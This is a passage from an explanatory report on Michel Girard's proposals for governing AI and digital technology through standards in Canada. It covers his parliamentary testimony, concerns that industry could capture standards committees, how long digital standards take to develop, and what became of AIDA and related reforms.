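The code would be voluntary, at least at first. An organization that broke it could lose its certification, and perhaps contracts that depend on it, whereas breaking a regulation can lead to a fine or prosecution. Girard compared the code with statutory instruments and argued that codes, standards and conformity assessment can achieve the same outcomes as laws and enforcement.

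The building code is weak evidence for this, because provinces and territories make it law and inspectors enforce it. A voluntary code has most influence where customers insist on it, which governments can do through procurement. In 2019, for instance, the federal housing agency required bidders for a data archiving contract to comply with ISO 27001, an information security standard. That approach could work for digital infrastructure, which governments buy. A social media company that earns its money from advertising would lose much less by ignoring a voluntary code. Girard thought a future task force might want to target the technologies and platforms that do the most harm.

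### Who decides what is fair?

All four proposals would leave some contested choices to committees. When Girard presented the New Approach in 2024, a member of Parliament asked him whether there were limits to what an "unaccountable body" should decide about matters such as online harm. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Témoignages* (2024), the French record of the meeting, he replied that regulators vote on the balanced committees and that a standard does not proceed if they jointly reject it. Canadians can amend an international standard that is too weak, and the authority that adopts a standard makes the final decision on its content. He did not name any subject that standards bodies should stay out of.

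The regulators' veto is a safeguard, but it only lets them reject what others have drafted. Girard wrote that committee chairs and conveners "hold the pen", and that latecomers struggle to get their ideas in after the first edition. A company that shapes the draft can gain a standard built around its own patents. He also conceded that the links between Canadian regulators and standards committees are "almost invisible to the uninitiated".

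It is also unclear how the final decision on a standard would work under the New Approach. If a minister's request makes the standard binding as soon as the committee finishes it, there is no later decision in which to reject or change it. A formal approval step like the European Commission's review would fix this and, judging by the first AI standard, need not add more than a few months.

NFU's *Annual Regulatory Modernization Bill Consultation*, a submission from Canada's National Farmers Union, objected that documents incorporated by reference escape review by the joint parliamentary committee that scrutinizes regulations. Girard's amendment might improve on this by making standards statutory instruments, which the committee could review unless the amendment's drafters exempted them. People would also need free access to the standards. Many standards organizations earn their income from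 sales, but Girard noted that Canadian ones have begun to open up access to mandatory texts and that the Digital Governance Standards Institute gives all of its standards away.

In Europe, groups other than industry did take part. The consumer organization ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and trade unionists attended the Copenhagen meeting. But according to a European Ombudsman case, a complainant had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts in JTC 21. Girard promised both speed and broad participation. The standards bodies' decision to hand late drafts to a small group of people who were already active may have saved time, but it narrowed participation in the drafting.

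Committees are good at deciding how to measure something. In the loan example, a committee could specify how many applications the accountant must sample and how to calculate the error rate for each neighbourhood. Whether a bank may approve 80% of one group and 60% of another is a question about rights, and legislators could answer it in the act itself. The committee would then have a narrower, more technical job, but Parliament would argue longer before the minister could ask for a standard, and Girard designed the New Approach to avoid that kind of delay.

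## Whom has he advised, and what has come of his proposals?

Girard's proposals can take effect only if a legislature, a regulator or a standards body adopts them. Since leaving SCC he has addressed all three, and he has advised some of the organizations that would do the work. Most of the evidence for these advisory roles comes from undated speaker notes that describe each role in half a sentence.

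A speaker page for FWD50, a conference on digital government, says he takes part in the CIO Strategy Council's work on standards and advises the Chartered Professional Accountants of Canada on data governance. He was due to speak in a session on securing connected devices, and the session description mentions the pandemic, so the page dates from 2020 or later. None of his author notes lists a committee post at the council, which became the Digital Governance Council, or at its standards institute. His only documented post of this kind was as co-chair of the working group for SCC's data collaborative. In 2024 he spoke to members of Parliament about "my process for digital standards", so he may have sat on one of the institute's committees as an ordinary member.

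Chartered Professional Accountants of Canada writes on its event page that he "advised" the organization, so that work had probably ended by then. Neither page describes the advice. The connection matters because his plan for checking AI services through assurance engagements would bring accountants a good deal of new business.

According to his biographical notes, he also helps innovative companies reach foreign markets. The Wilson Center page describes this in nearly the same words as the others. The work continues what he did at SCC, but the notes name no clients, so its results can't be judged.

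### Talks to officials and students

His talks are better documented. In a webcast on standards, published in December 2020 as part of *The New Economy Series*, he shared a panel with Marta Janczarski of SCC and Keith Jansa, then executive director of the CIO Strategy Council. The Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal employees, ran the series with CIGI.

Girard advised regulators to contact SCC if they planned to regulate a new technology and found no standard for it. He also advised them to join the committees, and to cite standards "as amended from time to time" so that their regulations would stay current. His example was the garage door opener. People were hacking the devices and doors were hitting people, and he recalled that the responsible body had issued 11 versions of its standard in five years. A regulation that named the first version would have been ten versions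 behind by the end. The example shows why automatic updating helps, but it is an easy case because nobody disputes that garage doors should be safe.

Girard gave the third seminar in a 2022–2023 series on data and AI at the University of Toronto Mississauga. According to the university's *Mastering Digital Technologies, Governance, and Value Chains Hosted by Michel Girard*, he presented his two tracks for checking AI and listed accuracy, explainability, resilience, safety and reliability as the criteria for products. He accepted that an assurance engagement could never prove that a service was safe.

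Girard spent much of the seminar advising organizations on how to manage data. He said they should first work out who collects, controls and analyses their data, then start with a small, budgeted strategy and write a policy on sharing. He also said that there was no accepted way to value a data set, and that data might have negative value after accounting for the risks of misuse and leaks. This complicates the expectation in his 2019 brief that organizations would put a price on the data they shared. A second recorded talk, University of Toronto Mississauga's *Data Value Chains*, covers similar topics. Both were guest talks, and there is no sign that he taught a course.

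### Before parliamentarians

On 26 September 2023, Girard briefed parliamentarians on his "New Approach" paper at the invitation of two senators and CIGI. In a press release the next day, *Canada Needs a New Approach to Digital Rule Making*, Senators Yuen Pau Woo and Colin Deacon (2023) backed his call to amend the Statutory Instruments Act. Deacon complained that "we regulate in decades, whereas technology now evolves in months", and Woo said that Canada was behind its peers. The release gives no attendance figures and announces no bill.

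Eight months later, on 27 May 2024, he presented the same paper to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates. According to its minutes (2024), the committee was studying federal regulatory modernization, a much broader subject than AI. The other witnesses came from an employers' council, a chamber of commerce and a railway company, and members spent a good part of the meeting on ports, the carbon tax and a possible strike by border officers. The committee had, however, paid to have Girard's paper translated.

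Julie Vignola of the Bloc Québécois asked whether regulating AI before legislating would be the wrong order and less democratic. Girard answered that legislation had to come first, to set out what people must and must not do. According to openparliament.ca, he said regulators would then have standards written under the law, revise them often, assess the results, and write regulations once the technology had matured.

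This order is reasonable, but it weakens his case on speed. If an act has to come first, the year he allowed for writing mandatory AI standards starts only when Parliament has passed it or, at the earliest, when a bill is far enough along for committees to work from the draft.

Stephanie Kusie, a Conservative, asked about the federal "one-for-one" rule, which requires the government to offset each new regulatory burden on business by removing an old one. Girard said he saw few reports on whether laws achieved what legislators expected, and he thought that using standards instead of full regulations would reduce the burden while keeping people safe. But a standard with the force of law can cost a company as much as a regulation with the same content. Norma Kozhaya of the Quebec Employers' Council had pointed out that the rule covers only regulations, while laws, policies and guidelines also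 affect businesses. The rule might not count mandatory standards either, in which case the official burden would shrink while the actual burden on companies stayed the same.

Two members asked about regulatory sandboxes, which the 2024 federal budget had mentioned. Girard told Vignola that a sandbox is a place to experiment with ways to comply with an act. According to openparliament.ca, he said that regulators start the conversation, participants build and test prototypes, and somebody analyses the results. Treasury Board papers seemed to require that sandboxes be used before a technology went on sale. Girard told the Liberal member Jenica Atwin that this was unrealistic because Canadians are "takers when it comes to technology". He wanted regulators to use sandboxes for products already on the market, such as a new social media platform or generative AI system.

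He is probably right that Canada often gets no earlier chance. But by then the public has already been exposed to whatever the sandbox is meant to find. A regulator would also need some power over the company, since a firm already selling its product has less reason to take part than one waiting for permission.

### Can industry capture the committees?

Taylor Bachrach of the New Democratic Party asked whether there were limits to what standards bodies should decide, and told Girard that the process for making standards sounded "an awful lot like" the one for making regulations. Girard replied that the standards process had the right checks and balances and that the digital standards institute could finish a standard in a year. Bachrach still found the difference between the two processes "somewhat nuanced".

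He later raised the issue of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to control the rules. Labour groups had told him that government drafts regulations with industry and then consults unions on something "essentially written without them". Girard pointed to the rules requiring committees to be balanced and to deal with every comment. He added that in digital standards, anyone can join a committee or read the drafts.

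Atwin then mentioned a worry that incorporation by reference gives the bureaucracy too much power. Girard said he completely disagreed. According to the House of Commons transcript, he cited his nine years at SCC and said that regulators who use standards help write them. He added, "There's no regulatory capture or industry capture," and said the biggest problem was that people did not know enough about standards.

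That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statements. In 2016 he conceded to another Commons committee that small firms often lacked the time and money to take part. In the 2020 webcast he told public servants, much as he had argued in 2018, that standards "only reflect the views of those who will invest the time and the resources", and that nobody would speak for those who stayed away. This was good advice for the regulators he was trying to persuade to attend, but it also describes how a committee with open membership can end up serving the companies that can afford to send people.

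Most Canadian technology companies could not easily send anyone to a committee. Stevenson and da Mota report in the CIGI article *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that 85% of them have fewer than 10 employees. A company of eight that sends one person is without an eighth of its staff during the meeting. A tenants' association or a small union would have the same difficulty. The balance rules would still stop large companies from outvoting everybody else, but they cannot ensure that the other members have had time to read the draft.

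Public review is cheaper, since anyone can comment without joining. But it comes after the committee has written a draft, which is roughly what the unions had complained about to Bachrach. Paying consumer groups, unions and small firms to attend from the first meeting would be better. Girard did not suggest this at the hearing, although SCC had such a fund for international committees when he worked there.

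None of this proves that companies have captured any particular Canadian standard. Girard had watched many standards committees at work and may have seen no case of it. But he relied on his own experience and gave the committee no figures on who attends, who drafts or whose comments are accepted.

### Does a digital standard take a year?

The one-year figure is easier to check. Jansa had similarly said in the 2020 webcast that his council developed standards "in months, not years". The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Work Program* (2026) lists its projects for July 2026 and gives dates for several of them.

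On 8 July 2026, the institute published a standard on where data is stored and which country's law governs it. This was more than 19 months after public review opened on 28 November 2024, and the committee must have spent time on the draft before that. A standard on digital wallets had remained at an early stage since June 2025. Other projects moved faster. One on the digital capabilities of non-profit organizations moved to a later stage about six weeks after public comments closed.

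The list does not explain the delays, which could come from disagreement, a shortage of volunteers or a wait for approval. Developing a digital standard in a year seems possible, as the council's 2019 standard on automated decisions had suggested, but Girard was wrong to present that as the normal time. These standards are also voluntary, and companies would probably fight harder over mandatory ones.

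### What happened afterwards

It is unclear whether the government operations committee ever reported on its study. Parliament's prorogation in January 2025 ended any study still open and stopped the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) from becoming law. Stevenson and da Mota write that AIDA had spent nearly three years in Parliament without producing an enforceable rule.

AIDA's end left Girard's plan for AI without the law it needed. A minister could now request mandatory standards only under some other law, such as one on privacy or product safety. His forecast that Canada would have no AI regulations before 2028 looks right so far. Nobody has tried his alternative, so it is unclear whether it would have been quicker.

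The federal government launched a new AI strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026. Stevenson and da Mota describe privacy and online safety laws as a major pillar of it. The role it gives to standards is less clear. Stevenson and da Mota's article does not mention Girard, but their recommendations overlap with his. They want Canada to anchor its domestic rules to international standards and to have tests done in one market accepted in another. Girard told public servants much the same in 2020, with the slogan "one standard, one test". But Stevenson and da Mota doubt that Canada should write its own comprehensive AI regime, because small companies would have to comply with it on top of foreign ones. Girard's mandatory national standards could create the same extra burden, unless the committees mostly adopted international texts.

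The Statutory Instruments Act has not changed either. Girard told the 2024 hearing that he had met a couple of times with Anita Anand, then president of the Treasury Board, and that she liked the idea of incorporating standards by reference. Departments already do that, so her interest did not amount to support for a separate track.

By February 2026 Senator Woo, one of Girard's supporters, was joint chair of the Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations, which reviews statutory instruments. At a meeting that month one of the committee's lawyers, Geoffrey Hilton, presented a nuclear safety regulation that had missed the act's seven-day deadline for registration. Another, Julie Béchard, reminded members during a different case that their mandate covers legality and procedure, not the underlying policy. If Parliament did make standards statutory instruments, the committee could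 therefore check whether a minister had the power to request an AI standard, but not whether the standard treated people fairly.

The government has since concentrated on cutting rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Red Tape Review Progress Report* proposes a committee with the provinces and territories and federal legislation to remove unnecessary rules. Bill C-15, which the Department of Justice Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) dates to 26 March 2026, came closer to something Girard had supported. Before the bill passed, robsonj explained in *I'm reading the BIA Part 1. What, you're not?* that it proposed a new section of the Red Tape Reduction Act on exemptions to encourage innovation, competitiveness or economic growth.

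This resembles a sandbox, though nothing links Girard to the section. He had described sandboxes as places to find out how to comply with a law, whereas an exemption excuses a company from complying, at least for a while. An exemption is just deregulation unless the government attaches conditions and tests the results, in which case it could serve his purpose.

The standards institute's work comes closest to his ideas. Its 2026 list includes projects on data portability in finance, data governance in health care and transport, and AI that helps doctors make clinical decisions. The July standard covers where data is stored, one of the issues he had wanted standards to settle since 2018. But many of the people who worked on SCC's data roadmap wanted similar things. The list names committees and no individuals, so his contribution, if any, is unknown.

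His framing of the problem has also come up again in Parliament. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #21 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, the Liberal member Leslie Church spoke of the struggle to adapt standards from an era of physical products. Girard was not a witness, but one of the witnesses, Matthew da Mota, had previously managed a programme on AI risks at CIGI. The idea may have come through the think tank, though it is also fairly obvious.

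Girard's latest documented works are the 2024 brief on a model code for digital safety and his testimony in May of that year. No publication or talk of his from 2025 or 2026 is known. The Wilson Center's undated page still lists him as a senior fellow at CIGI, but the last dated record of that affiliation is the witness list for the 2024 hearing.
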